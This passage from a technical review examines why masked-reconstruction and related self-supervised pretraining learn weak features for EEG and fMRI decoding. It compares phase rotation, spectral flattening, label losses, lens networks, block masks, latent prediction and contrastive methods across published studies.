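| Covariance noise | 0.570 | 0.262 | 0.118 |
| Plain noise | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| No pretraining (random encoder) | – | 0.146 | – |

An encoder pretrained without any real EEG waveforms reconstructed real EEG almost as well as one pretrained on real recordings, and its features were as useful. The difference in κ was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.012. EEGNet lost more than a quarter of its average score on the same signals, and the loss varied widely across tasks.

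| Task | Probe, pretrained on real EEG | Probe, pretrained on shared rotation | EEGNet, real EEG | EEGNet, shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 9 people | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.440 | 0.168 |
| Motor imagery, 109 people | 0.124 | 0.115 | 0.395 | 0.075 |
| ERP | −0.013 | −0.005 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| SSVEP | 0.724 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| Sleep staging | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.554 |
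| Abnormal EEG | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.532 | 0.561 |

Pretraining helps on the last three tasks, where the spectra and cross-spectra contain nearly everything EEGNet can use. It hardly helps on motor imagery and ERPs, where EEGNet depends on information that the rotation removes. Both pretrained encoders fail on ERPs, so their matching results are no evidence that spectra are enough for ERPs.

The fall to zero on ERPs is expected, because the response follows the stimulus by a roughly fixed delay and so sits in the same part of every window, while the rotation smears it across the window differently each time. The motor imagery score drops but stays above zero, probably because the spectra still show where on the head a rhythm was weak, but not when it weakened.

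EEGNet's scores are an imperfect measure of what the signals contain, though. With only 32 labelled windows per class, EEGNet did much better on rotated signals than on real ones for SSVEP (about 0.58 against 0.07), sleep staging (0.42 against 0.26) and abnormal EEG (0.32 against 0.11). Rotation cannot add information about the label, but fresh random phases in every batch give the network more varied examples, which helps when it has few. The drops on motor imagery and ERPs with full labels could therefore understate how much label information rotation removes.

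The results for covariance noise and separate rotations show how badly reconstruction can rank pretraining signals. Covariance noise has no correlation between one moment and the next, so a network trained on it can learn only to predict an electrode from other electrodes at the same instant. This spatial interpolation, which volume conduction makes possible, is enough alone to give an R² of 0.570 on real EEG, 87% of what full pretraining reaches. With separate rotations, a hidden patch has no consistent phase relation to the other electrodes, and the R² is close to zero.

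Yet the encoder with an R² of 0.053 learned better features on average. On sleep staging, it kept 83% of the gain that pretraining on real EEG gives over a random encoder, compared with 44% for covariance noise. On abnormal EEG, the shares were 68% and 49%. Covariance noise did better on SSVEP, with 73% against 46%. The ranking of the two averages held with a larger encoder and with other pretext tasks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

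### Other objectives, encoders and sizes

Reconstructing raw values might be the whole problem, so Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also tried latent prediction, which keeps raw values out of the loss. The first encoder receives only the visible patches, and a small network then predicts the features that a second encoder, the teacher, computes for the hidden ones. The teacher receives the complete window, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, updated as 0.999 × old + 0.001 × new. The researchers also tried SimCLR, a contrastive method, and LaBraM's own task of predicting discrete codes. The table gives the average probe κ on the same six datasets.

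| Encoder and pretext task | Random encoder | Real EEG | Shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE-small, latent prediction | 0.146 | 0.354 | 0.349 |
| REVE-small, latent prediction and reconstruction | 0.146 | 0.352 | 0.349 |
| REVE-small, SimCLR | 0.147 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| REVE-small, reconstruction, five times the training | 0.146 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
| REVE-base (69 million weights), reconstruction | 0.181 | 0.368 | 0.364 |
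| LUNA, reconstruction | 0.169 | 0.243 | 0.244 |
| CBraMod, reconstruction | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.228 |
| LaBraM, discrete codes | 0.144 | 0.234 | 0.249 |

Latent prediction followed the same pattern. It scored within 0.01 of reconstruction on real EEG and stayed at chance on ERPs. CBraMod has the only sizeable gap in the table, but that gap comes from the SSVEP dataset, where its probe was unstable, and shrinks to 0.002 without that dataset. Pretraining on real EEG did not help two other contrastive models, BIOT and BENDR, so their results could not be used to test the idea.

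The match is close but probably not exact. When the researchers extended the comparison to 27 datasets, REVE-small, CBraMod, LUNA and SimCLR all scored slightly higher after pretraining on real EEG, by 0.007 to 0.015. The 95% intervals excluded zero for REVE-small and CBraMod. REVE-base also scored 0.024 higher on abnormal EEG after real pretraining. Real waveforms seem to help, but the benefit is very small compared with the gain over a random encoder.

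SimCLR looked more promising when pretrained on the motor-imagery recordings themselves. An attention probe then scored 0.22 on new people, compared with 0.07 after reconstruction pretraining. But pretraining SimCLR on rotated versions of those recordings gave 0.19, so spectra and cross-spectra account for most of the improvement. With a probe that keeps the electrodes separate, SimCLR lost its advantage (0.23, compared with 0.26 for reconstruction). On ERPs, SimCLR stayed at chance.

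These results show that spectra and cross-spectra are sufficient for the benefit of pretraining. An encoder pretrained on real EEG may also use other information, since two encoders can reach the same score by different means. To test this, the researchers gave the 23 published encoders and their random copies rotated versions of the labelled recordings. If pretraining had taught an encoder to use waveforms, its advantage over the random copy should have shrunk. The average advantage changed by less than 0.01 in each of the five main task families. The test could detect a loss, because separate rotations lowered the advantage by 0.036 on clinical tasks and 0.083 on SSVEP. An encoder could still represent waveforms in a way that does not improve its score on any of these tasks.

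These pretraining runs used at most 69 million weights, 23,164 hours of recordings and 43 passes through the data. A much larger network, or one trained on a much larger archive, might learn more from the waveforms.

### Changing the spectrum and keeping the phases

Bindra and Panwar trained classifiers on normal recordings and tested them on altered ones. To alter a recording, they removed the 1/f background from the amplitudes of its frequency components, kept the phases, and rebuilt the signal. As a control, they also decomposed and rebuilt recordings without changing the amplitudes.

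Removing the background lowered accuracy on the tasks that survive phase rotation. EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 0.939 to 0.502, chance level, at telling wakefulness from sleep, and from 0.804 to 0.707 at detecting abnormal EEG. On left- versus right-hand motor imagery it barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.739. The same network could still separate two stages of sleep, N2 and N3, about as well as before, so the operation does not destroy all the useful information in the signal.

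They also tested seven pretrained EEG models on abnormal EEG. Six scored 0.057 to 0.110 lower without the background. The seventh, BENDR, fell to chance even on the control recordings, so its result can't show whether the background matters. Age could explain part of these losses, since the patients with abnormal EEG were older and the background changes with age. But three supervised networks still lost 0.08 to 0.21 after the researchers paired patients of the same sex and similar age.

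Bindra and Panwar's flattening experiment tests something narrower than phase rotation does. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues retrained EEGNet on the transformed signals, so its score reflects the information a decoder can still extract from them. Bindra and Panwar's original classifiers were not trained on flattened signals, so a drop in accuracy shows what those classifiers relied on. Simpler classifiers that Bindra and Panwar trained directly on flattened spectra recovered some of the lost accuracy on certain tasks.

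They also applied the method to 21,375 electrocardiograms. Three networks trained to tell normal from abnormal recordings lost 0.32 to 0.36 when the background was removed, and about 0.30 after matching for age and sex. The background is a strong cue in at least one other kind of recording. But these networks learned from labels, and the model of the background fitted electrocardiograms poorly, so the evidence that a pretext task needs only spectra and cross-spectra still comes from EEG alone.

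### Adding the labels and taking them away

Poor features for motor imagery could also come from pretraining on hospital recordings, in which hardly anyone imagines moving a hand. To remove that explanation, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained REVE-small from random weights on each task's own recordings, about 24,000 windows per task. One copy learned by masked reconstruction alone. The other started from the same weights and minimised

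L_recon + 0.02·L_label

L_recon is the mean absolute error on the hidden patches. L_label is the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the average of the encoder's tokens for the complete window.

After 4.1 million windows, or about 170 passes through the data, the researchers made two copies of the encoder trained with labels. One copy continued with both losses and the other with reconstruction alone. Both trained on another 8.2 million windows, in the same order and with the same masks. At every checkpoint, they fitted a new probe on recordings from people who were not in the encoder's training data, then tested it on a third group of people. The table gives κ averaged over three runs.

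| Training | Motor imagery | ERP | Sleep staging | Abnormal EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only, 4.1 million windows | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.402 | 0.497 |
| With labels, 4.1 million windows | 0.367 | 0.277 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Labels kept, 12.3 million windows | 0.291 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.512 |
| Labels removed, 12.3 million windows | 0.146 | 0.013 | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| Reconstruction only, 12.3 million windows | 0.065 | −0.003 | 0.416 | 0.515 |

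The encoder is large enough to represent imagined movements and ERPs, and the recordings contain the necessary information, but it does not learn to do so through reconstruction. Better features also increase reconstruction loss very little. On motor imagery and ERPs, the loss on hidden patches was at most 0.74% higher with labels than without.

Reconstruction also does not preserve such features once the encoder has learned them. On ERPs, κ fell from 0.277 to 0.094 within 250 updates of removing the labels, although the encoder had taken 2,000 updates to learn those features. On motor imagery, κ fell more slowly, from 0.367 to 0.290 after 250 updates and 0.214 after 1,000. Weight decay cannot be the main cause, because at the settings used it shrinks each weight by only about 1% in 250 updates. The reconstruction updates themselves must therefore be overwriting the features.

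The motor imagery score also fell in the copy that kept its labels, from 0.367 to 0.291. The encoder saw the same 24,000 windows about 500 times, so it may have begun to overfit to the people in its training set. With five times the weight on the label loss, the copy with labels ended higher, at 0.329. That run's reconstruction loss on motor imagery was 2.1% above the reference at first but 1.9% below it by the end. The researchers made only one such run per task, so this is at best weak evidence that labels can help reconstruction in the long term.

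Several other explanations failed. Restarting the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) after the labels were removed made little difference. Two other encoders, CBraMod and LUNA, behaved the same way. Training with labels raised κ on motor imagery from 0.02 to 0.43 for CBraMod and from 0.14 to 0.38 for LUNA, but at most 14% of the gain remained after further reconstruction training without labels.

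The choice of probe matters more. On motor imagery, the gap between keeping and removing the labels was 0.138 with the standard attention probe. With a probe that keeps the electrodes separate, it was only 0.027, about as large as its variation between runs. Some of the information about imagined movement was evidently still present but harder to read. On ERPs, the gap was large with either probe.

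Reconstruction's results do not seem to come from having too few examples of the events that matter. The windows were already aligned to the cue or stimulus, and using windows cut at arbitrary times made no difference to the probe results. On ERPs, training on 7.5 times as many aligned windows lowered the reconstruction loss from about 0.35 to 0.33 but left decoding at chance.

### Why the label is worth so little to the pretext task

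If an encoder could reconstruct a window perfectly, its features would have to contain the label. Real encoders reconstruct far less accurately, so the label is useful only to the extent that it reduces the remaining error. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' comparison with artificial signatures puts this reduction close to zero on motor imagery and ERPs. They gave their linear predictor the label as either the class's average waveform or its spectra and cross-spectra. The smallest signature they planted was 0.05 standard deviations, so their smaller estimates for motor imagery (0.03) and ERPs (0.015) are extrapolations. The estimates also apply only to a predictor that treats everyone alike. The shape of an ERP differs between people, which blurs the class average, so a network that adapted to each person could gain more from the label.

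A label can be little help in predicting individual values and still be easy to decode, because the loss averages over values while a classifier adds them up. As an invented example, suppose two classes differ by 0.03 standard deviations in each of 3,600 independent values. Knowing the class lowers the squared error on any one value by about 0.02%. But a classifier that sums all 3,600 separates the classes by 0.03 × √3,600 = 1.8 standard deviations and is right 82% of the time. Even an ideal reconstruction loss would therefore reward the encoder very little for representing the label.

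Another way to compare the two objectives is to look at the changes they ask for in the weights. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Bench*, computed the gradient of a masked-reconstruction loss and the gradient of a classification loss on the same EEG samples. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights against it. They compared the two by cosine similarity:

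cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁·g₂)/(‖g₁‖·‖g₂‖)

A similarity of 1 means that both losses would change the model in the same direction, 0 means that the changes are unrelated, and a negative value means that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The similarity was near zero or negative on most of their 14 datasets, and negative values, which they call conflicts, were frequent. The two losses also acted mainly on different layers in CBraMod.

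Xiong and colleagues conclude that pretraining by reconstruction gives a network a good starting point for time series in general but transfers little knowledge about the task. The frequency of gradient conflicts is weaker evidence than it may seem. They compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero and conflict half the time. Only a rate well above half would show that the losses oppose each other. The researchers also measured the gradients while fine-tuning on labels, when the weights may already have moved away from their pretrained values.

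If the classification and reconstruction gradients were merely unrelated, a small step that improves classification would leave the reconstruction loss almost unchanged. That would fit the finding that adding labels barely affected reconstruction, but it does not explain why the ERP features disappeared so quickly once the labels were gone. A measurement like Xiong and colleagues', taken during those first 250 updates, could show whether reconstruction training was actively removing the features or only drifting away from them.

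## Changing the task so that the shortcut fails

When an easy cue is enough to solve a pretext task, an engineer can remove the cue, hide the data around the target, or change what the model must predict. Most published attempts report a gain, usually of a few points, but fewer include an untrained encoder's score for comparison.

### Removing the cue automatically

Hand-made fixes work only for cues that somebody has noticed. Doersch and colleagues had to discover chromatic aberration before they could remove it, and Dave and colleagues had to suspect that a small patch could give away the order of video frames. Minderer and colleagues automated the search. They put a small network, which they call a lens, between the image and the encoder. The lens outputs a slightly altered copy of each image, and the encoder has to solve the pretext task on that copy. Let A(x) be the altered image, F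 the encoder with its prediction layer, and y the pretext answer, such as the angle of rotation. Training the encoder lowers

L_task = Σ ℓ(F(A(x)), y)

while training the lens lowers

L_lens = −L_task + λ·Σ ‖x − A(x)‖²

The minus sign means that the lens's loss falls when the encoder does worse. The second term penalises changes to the image, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Suppose the encoder detects rotation from a watermark, so its loss is close to 0. If the lens blurs the watermark and the encoder can only guess among four angles, the loss rises to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The blur lowers L_lens as long as λ times the squared difference between the original and blurred images is below 1.39. A watermark covers few pixels, so this penalty is small. The encoder then has to use other evidence of which way is up, such as the position of an animal's legs.

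In small photographs, a planted corner arrow that revealed the rotation cut the accuracy of a ten-class probe from 81.8% to 17.8%, and the lens restored it to 76.8%. With a planted colour shift, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. On ImageNet, with no planted cues, the gains were much smaller. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet's object classes and on Places205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and airfields.

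| Pretext task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Matching altered copies of an image | 43.7% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Relative patch position | 40.2% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 40.9% |

These gains are over baselines that already included the preprocessing fixes earlier researchers had designed by hand. The reported results use the best of five values of λ for each task, which probably overstates the lens's benefit a little. A lens did not improve the ImageNet probe results for SimCLR, a contrastive method with carefully chosen image alterations, though it did help on a range of other tasks.

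The lens may remove useful features. In one picture of a dog, a lens trained on the rotation task changed the eyes and nose even when changes were heavily penalized, and the legs when the penalty was lower. A dog classifier needs all of these. Minderer and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on raw as well as altered images (except in the matching task, for lack of memory). They gave the probe both sets of features side by side, and gave the baseline probe two copies of its features to keep the comparison fair. Training with a lens also changes what the encoder extracts from raw images, so their claim that the lens never reduces the information in the representation under this setup is too strong. The features of the altered images beat the baseline on their own, so the gain does not come only from combining two sets.

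Autocorrelation is harder for a lens to remove than a watermark because it runs through the whole signal. In the autoregressive example with ρ = 0.95, the closest signal with no correlation between time steps differs from the original by about 73% of the original's energy. The penalty for such a change would be extremely high. Minderer and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with the patch position task. They still had to standardise the colours of each patch by hand, probably because the penalty for shifting the colour of a whole image is too high. They tested only tasks in which the network classifies or matches images, not reconstruction.

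### Hiding data in blocks

A block mask removes a target's nearest neighbours, so the network has to interpolate from more distant points. In video, the usual version hides the same patches in every frame, so the network cannot copy a patch from the previous frame. *Region-Aware Reconstruction Strategy for Pre-training fMRI Foundation Model* (Doodipala, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of mask on brain scans of 973 children and young adults, some with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study pretrained a masked autoencoder with each mask, froze the encoder and trained a light classifier to detect ADHD. The table shows some of the results.

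| What the mask hides | Reconstruction loss | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points, different at each moment | 0.0263 | 62.8% | 0.678 |
| The same random points at every moment | 0.0311 | 63.8% | 0.680 |
| Whole frontal lobe | 0.0759 | 66.0% | 0.671 |
| Whole occipital lobe | 0.0893 | 64.9% | 0.658 |
| Whole cerebellum | 0.0601 | 68.1% | 0.720 |
| All limbic regions | 0.0455 | 68.1% | 0.752 |

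All 13 region masks gave higher accuracy than the best random mask. But the test set was a tenth of the participants, or about 97 people, so the largest gain amounts to about four more people classified correctly. The random masks also covered empty space outside the brain, which is trivial to reconstruct, while the region masks covered only brain tissue. The gain could therefore come from excluding empty space from the loss. A random mask restricted to the brain would test this. The region masks also hid very different amounts of the brain, from 4% for the structures beneath the cortex to 29% for the frontal lobe.

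*BaRISTA* (Oganesian, Hashemi and Shanechi, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, using electrodes implanted in the brains of ten epilepsy patients who watched films. The model predicts the features of hidden channels. The researchers varied two settings independently while keeping the hidden share of the data about the same. The first was the scale of the mask, which hid single channels, small patches of cortex called parcels, or whole lobes. The second was the position label the network received for each channel, which was the channel's own coordinates, its parcel or its lobe. They then fine-tuned each network to detect sentence onsets and to tell speech from other sounds. Each cell gives the AUC for the two tasks in that order.

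| Position label | Channels hidden | Parcels hidden | Lobes hidden | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.778 / 0.764 | 0.710 / 0.668 | 0.654 / 0.652 | 0.688 / 0.616 |
| Parcel | 0.862 / 0.869 | 0.861 / 0.866 | 0.841 / 0.845 | 0.683 / 0.627 |
| Lobe | 0.842 / 0.841 | 0.816 / 0.823 | 0.840 / 0.840 | 0.681 / 0.628 |

Hiding single channels gave the best score in every row of the results table. With coordinates as position labels, larger masks clearly lowered the scores, and on sentence onsets a network pretrained by hiding lobes did worse than one with no pretraining. The choice of position label affected scores more than the choice of mask, possibly because coordinates differ from patient to patient, while a parcel label lets the network apply what it learned from one patient to another. The pattern also held on test data from later in each recording, which matters because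 neighbouring segments of a recording resemble each other.

Reconstruction accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing these settings. After fine-tuning for reconstruction, the network with coordinate labels and parcel masks rebuilt hidden channels best, with an R² of 0.646, but it was among the weaker decoders. Implanted electrodes mix signals much less than scalp electrodes, so hiding one channel already removes most of the easy information about it. Larger masks might be more useful for scalp recordings.

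In *S-JEPA*, Guetschel, Moreau and Tangermann (2024) hid all scalp electrodes within a sphere around a randomly chosen one, with a diameter of 40%, 60% or 80% of the head. They pretrained a model on recordings from 40 people and tested it on motor imagery, ERP and SSVEP tasks in seven others. They found no clear effect of mask size, though seven people are too few to detect a small one.

*Brain-Semantoks* (Gijsen, Schulz and Ritter, 2025) groups 457 brain regions into nine functional networks and cuts each network's fMRI signal into 40-second patches. It compares ways of hiding patches by the balanced accuracy of linear probes, averaged over ten tasks such as diagnosing schizophrenia and predicting age, where chance averages about 39%. Hiding random patches gave 51.0%, and hiding rectangular blocks of the network-by-time grid gave 49.7%. Hiding whole networks gave 52.1%, hiding every network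 for a stretch of time gave 51.5%, and alternating between these two gave 52.4%. A block removes the shortcut only if it covers the places from which the hidden values can be predicted. The rectangular blocks may have done badly because neighbouring rows of the grid need not be related networks.

### When the mask hides too much

Warner and colleagues used the widest range of masks, partly to match how real recordings lose data. The table shows how often they drew each kind during training.

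| What the mask hides | Steps 0–250,000 | 250,000–440,000 | 440,000–580,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random whole channels | 12.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Scattered pieces of single channels | 12.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| All channels for 0.25 to 2 seconds at a time | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Some channels for such stretches | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| All but a standard layout of 8 to 64 electrodes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
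| All but 8 to 64 evenly spread electrodes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| All channels in some of eight scalp regions | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| All but the electrodes of a consumer headset | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The last four masks should defeat interpolation between neighbours, and the loss stalled on them. The researchers suspect that missing information is the cause. Algebra supports this for the sparsest headset, which has four electrodes. A linear rule that sees four voltages at one moment can only output weighted sums of four fixed scalp maps, so its R² can't exceed the share of variance in the four largest principal components, however many channels it has to fill in. A network can do better by using other moments and nonlinear relations, but only if they contain the missing information.

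Warner and colleagues did not train the same model without the hard masks, so their results don't show whether the masks helped or harmed the features. They tested whether only the final layer had specialised in reconstruction, which would leave better features in the earlier layers. Classifiers on earlier layers did better on some datasets, but not consistently.

### Predicting features instead of values

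Latent prediction should spare the encoder from modelling noise, because the teacher network that supplies the targets can leave noise out of its features. *Brain-JEPA* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to fMRI, with targets chosen to block interpolation. The encoder sees one block of data, covering some brain regions over some stretch of time. A second network then predicts the teacher's features for other regions at the same time, the same regions at other times, and other regions at other times. In the last case, the network cannot copy from either the same region or the same moment.

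The model was pretrained on about 32,000 people and fine-tuned to predict age and sex in people it had not seen. Its age predictions correlated with actual age at 0.718, compared with 0.632 for BrainLM, a masked autoencoder that reconstructs raw fMRI, and 0.487 for the same network without pretraining. Its accuracy for sex was 88.2%, compared with 86.5% for BrainLM and 82.6% without pretraining. With the three-way targets, the model reached or passed the peak performance of ordinary block targets after 50 to 200 passes through the data instead of 300.

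However, Brain-JEPA and BrainLM differ in their targets, their masks and the way they represent a region's position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of latent prediction. Brain-JEPA also had no advantage when Gijsen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 12 tasks, averaging 47.1% against BrainLM's 47.5%. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached 50.7% using only the correlations between regions.

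Latent targets can also change slowly and be easy to predict. In raw prediction the target is fixed, but in latent prediction it comes from the encoder's own features, so training can lower the loss by making those features easier to predict. The easiest feature to predict is a constant, and this failure is called collapse. Safeguards that force features to vary rule out the constant, but the next easiest feature is one that barely changes between the visible and hidden parts of the input.

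Suppose a signal has four independent components. The table gives invented values for each component's variance and for the correlation ρ between its visible and hidden parts. Predicting a component's raw values reduces the error by ρ² times its variance. For a feature that a safeguard has scaled to variance 1, the remaining error is 1 − ρ².

| Component | Variance | ρ | Raw error removed | Latent error left |
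|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background activity | 10 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| Slow drift of the electrode | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| Brief response to an event | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| Private noise | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With raw targets, the background dominates because it is large. Latent targets remove this bias towards strong components, but an encoder with one feature would then encode the drift because it is the most predictable component, even though it is tiny and useless. The brief response comes third under both objectives. This fits the EEG experiment of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, in which performance on ERPs was at chance with both latent prediction and reconstruction.

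Each region's fMRI signal has a fixed offset that comes from the scanner. It is the slowest possible component, since it stays the same throughout a recording. Dong and colleagues rescaled each region using statistics pooled across participants, so each person's offsets remained in the data. Gijsen and colleagues found that linear probes on Brain-JEPA and BrainLM performed at chance on a dataset whose preprocessing had removed the offsets. The models' features may depend on the offsets, or the models may perform poorly on unfamiliar input. Gijsen and colleagues avoided the offsets by rescaling each region within each scan.

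In S-JEPA, a local encoder turns roughly each second of each electrode's signal into a token, and a transformer relates the tokens to one another to predict the latent representations of the hidden ones. The best classifiers discarded the transformer and put a trainable mixture of electrodes in front of the local encoder. When Guetschel and colleagues kept a transformer they had pretrained on 16-second windows, accuracy was often at chance. The best motor-imagery accuracy was 65% on a two-class task where the best published methods average 85%, although six of the seven test people were known to be hard to classify. In one run, the loss reached its lowest point so early that the stopping rule ended training after 12 passes through the data. Another run also hit an early low but recovered and trained for much longer. A low latent loss is even harder to interpret than a low reconstruction loss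 because the target changes during training.

### Matching two stretches of one recording

Self-distillation also uses a teacher, but asks for agreement between two views of the same example. Gijsen and colleagues took two crops of 200 seconds from each six-minute fMRI scan. The student network receives both crops with 65% to 85% of the tokens hidden, and the teacher receives them complete. Let s₁ and s₂ be the student's summary vectors for the two crops, and t₁ and t₂ the teacher's. Training lowers

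‖s₁ − t₂‖² + ‖s₂ − t₁‖² − γ·R

where R is zero if every scan gets the same vector and grows as the vectors vary in more directions. A second term asks the student to predict the teacher's features for the hidden tokens. The aim is a summary that holds for the whole scan and leaves out momentary noise.

This method had a shortcut of its own. When each token represented a single brain region, the student's predictions of the hidden tokens reached a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the teacher's features almost immediately and stayed there, and probes on the features did poorly. Gijsen and colleagues call this partial collapse, because the features were so simple that the student could easily predict them. Grouping the regions into nine networks improved the probes, but training was still unstable at the start. They fixed this with a temporary loss term that averages each network's tokens over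 time and matches the averages between crops. The probes averaged 50.9% without the term, 52.4% with it active for the first 5% of training, and 49.6% with it active throughout. The time average is the slowest-changing target available, so it stabilized early training but held the model back later.

Matching whole crops mattered more than predicting hidden tokens. Token prediction alone, which is close to the Brain-JEPA recipe, gave 47.3%, matching alone gave 50.1%, and the two together gave 52.4%. Linear probes on the final model averaged 52.7% over 12 tasks, two points above a support vector machine that used only correlations between regions.

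Two crops of 200 seconds from a scan of 360 seconds must share at least 40 seconds, so the network can match them partly by recognising the shared stretch. Gijsen and colleagues found that performance did not keep rising with crop length and suggest that longer crops make the matching too easy, though longer crops also leave less variety in the data. The method also favours whatever stays constant during a scan, including the person's age, sex and anatomy and any persistent movement or scanner effects. That suits diagnosis better than decoding momentary states. Still, a linear probe on the model distinguished whether a person was matching faces or shapes with 93.8% accuracy, against 81.5% for Brain-JEPA, so the features kept some information that changes during a scan.

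### Telling examples apart

Contrastive learning replaces reconstruction with a recognition task. The network sees two altered copies of an image, a and b, among copies of many other images k, and has to pick out the matching pair. The loss for one pair is

−log( exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(a, k)/τ) )

where sim measures how similar two feature vectors are, the sum includes b, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The network has no reason to model each pixel. But it also has no reason to learn more than it needs to tell the images apart, and Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, show how much this can cost.

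Each picture shows a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of an object. Suppose the network has to find a match among 256 such pictures. If its features identify only the digit, about 26 candidates remain and the loss is about ln 26 = 3.3. Once the features identify the photograph, one candidate remains and the loss is near 0, so adding the digit lowers it by almost nothing. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers on frozen features for three methods trained without labels, followed by networks trained directly on labels. Chance is 10% for both tasks.

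| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Contrastive loss plus inpainting | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Digit labels only | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Background labels only | 12.9% | 56.7% |
| Both kinds of label | 93.0% | 54.5% |

SimCLR's features contained almost nothing about the digit. BYOL, which only pulls matching views together, failed in the same way, so the problem is not specific to methods that compare different images. Making SimCLR's feature vector larger didn't help either. Li and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If a solution uses a vector of length 100, padding it with zeros to length 200 leaves every similarity, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The padded solution is a local minimum or a saddle point of the larger problem, and its loss can be very close to the best possible. The proof does not show that training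 gets stuck there, since networks can often escape saddle points.

The usual defence on ordinary photographs is to alter colours at random, because two crops of one image have matching colours. Without this step, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7% for SimCLR and from 71.1% to 60.4% for MoCo, another contrastive method. This defence works only if the engineer knows which cue to remove and no downstream task needs that cue. In the digit pictures, removing the background would ruin performance on the background task.

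Li and colleagues therefore added inpainting, in which the network also fills in missing patches. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus ten times the reconstruction error. A network that ignores the digit reconstructs its pixels badly, so minimizing this error encourages the network to store the digit. On face photographs, the added loss raised accuracy for age from 43.9% with SimCLR to 50.0% and for gender from 78.1% to 87.2%, while ethnicity stayed about the same. On ImageNet without colour alterations, the combined method still reached 65.9% accuracy. With all the usual alterations it gained nothing, scoring 71.0% against 71.1% for MoCo.

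The fix depends on the suppressed feature taking up many pixels, as a digit does. An ERP accounts for very little of an EEG signal's variance, so encoding it would barely reduce the reconstruction loss. In the experiments of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, adding reconstruction to latent prediction made no difference to the average probe score. It would be worth testing whether reconstruction helps contrastive learning on EEG when the suppressed feature is large and slow.

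### Adding labels or neglected frequencies

Adding a small label loss has been the most effective change so far on motor imagery and ERPs, but in Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain disappeared once they removed the labels. Weak labels, such as a person's age or whether their eyes were open, are easier to get because many recordings already include them.

However, labels also create shortcuts. In the digit pictures, the network trained only on digit labels classified the background with 11.4% accuracy, barely above chance. On the face photographs, a network trained only on age labels classified ethnicity with 45.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for one trained on ethnicity. Added labels therefore have to be related to the later task, which gives up some of the generality that self-supervised learning was meant to provide. Keeping the unlabelled loss should limit this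 loss of information, since it still rewards the network for encoding what the labels do not cover.

Another option is to reweight the loss by frequency. Suppose EEG power falls as 1/f² between 0.5 and 45 Hz, so the beta range (13 to 30 Hz) holds only 2% of the variance. Dividing the error at each frequency by the usual power there would raise the beta range's share of the loss to 17/44.5, or 38%. The range from 30 to 45 Hz, which often contains muscle noise, would get 34%.

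The extra weight is useful only if the network can predict the fast activity and predicting it requires the label. Flattening the spectrum of the autoregressive signal produces pure noise, which removes the shortcut but leaves nothing to learn. Real EEG contains predictable fast activity, mainly because nearby electrodes pick up the same sources. But when Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained one encoder with labels and one without, both reconstructed the 8 to 30 Hz range equally well, and only the one trained with labels decoded imagined movements. Better reconstruction of the right frequencies therefore does not guarantee better decoding. Lane and colleagues removed the largest components from the fMRI target with a similar aim, also without a clear gain.

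Predicting the strength of a rhythm might work better than predicting its waveform. A rhythm's phase drifts, so a network can't predict where the peaks will fall a second later, but the rhythm's strength changes more slowly. Wagh and colleagues used a target of this kind, the ratio of slow to fast activity, and it beat their symmetry task on five of six problems. But an engineer who can compute the target can also give it directly to the classifier, so this kind of pretraining has to beat the handcrafted feature itself.

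### Which remedies faced an untrained encoder

The studies used different comparisons, and only some of them can separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

| Remedy | Study | Main comparison | Untrained encoder in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Minderer and colleagues | Same pretext task without the lens | No |
| Region masks | Doodipala and colleagues | Random masks | No |
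| Mixture of masks | Warner and colleagues | Splines, other EEG models, handcrafted features | No |
| Mask and position scale | Oganesian and colleagues | Two earlier models | Yes, fine-tuned |
| Latent prediction, EEG | Guetschel and colleagues | Other mask sizes and window lengths | Yes, fine-tuned |
| Latent prediction, fMRI | Dong and colleagues | BrainLM and supervised models | Yes, trained on the labels |
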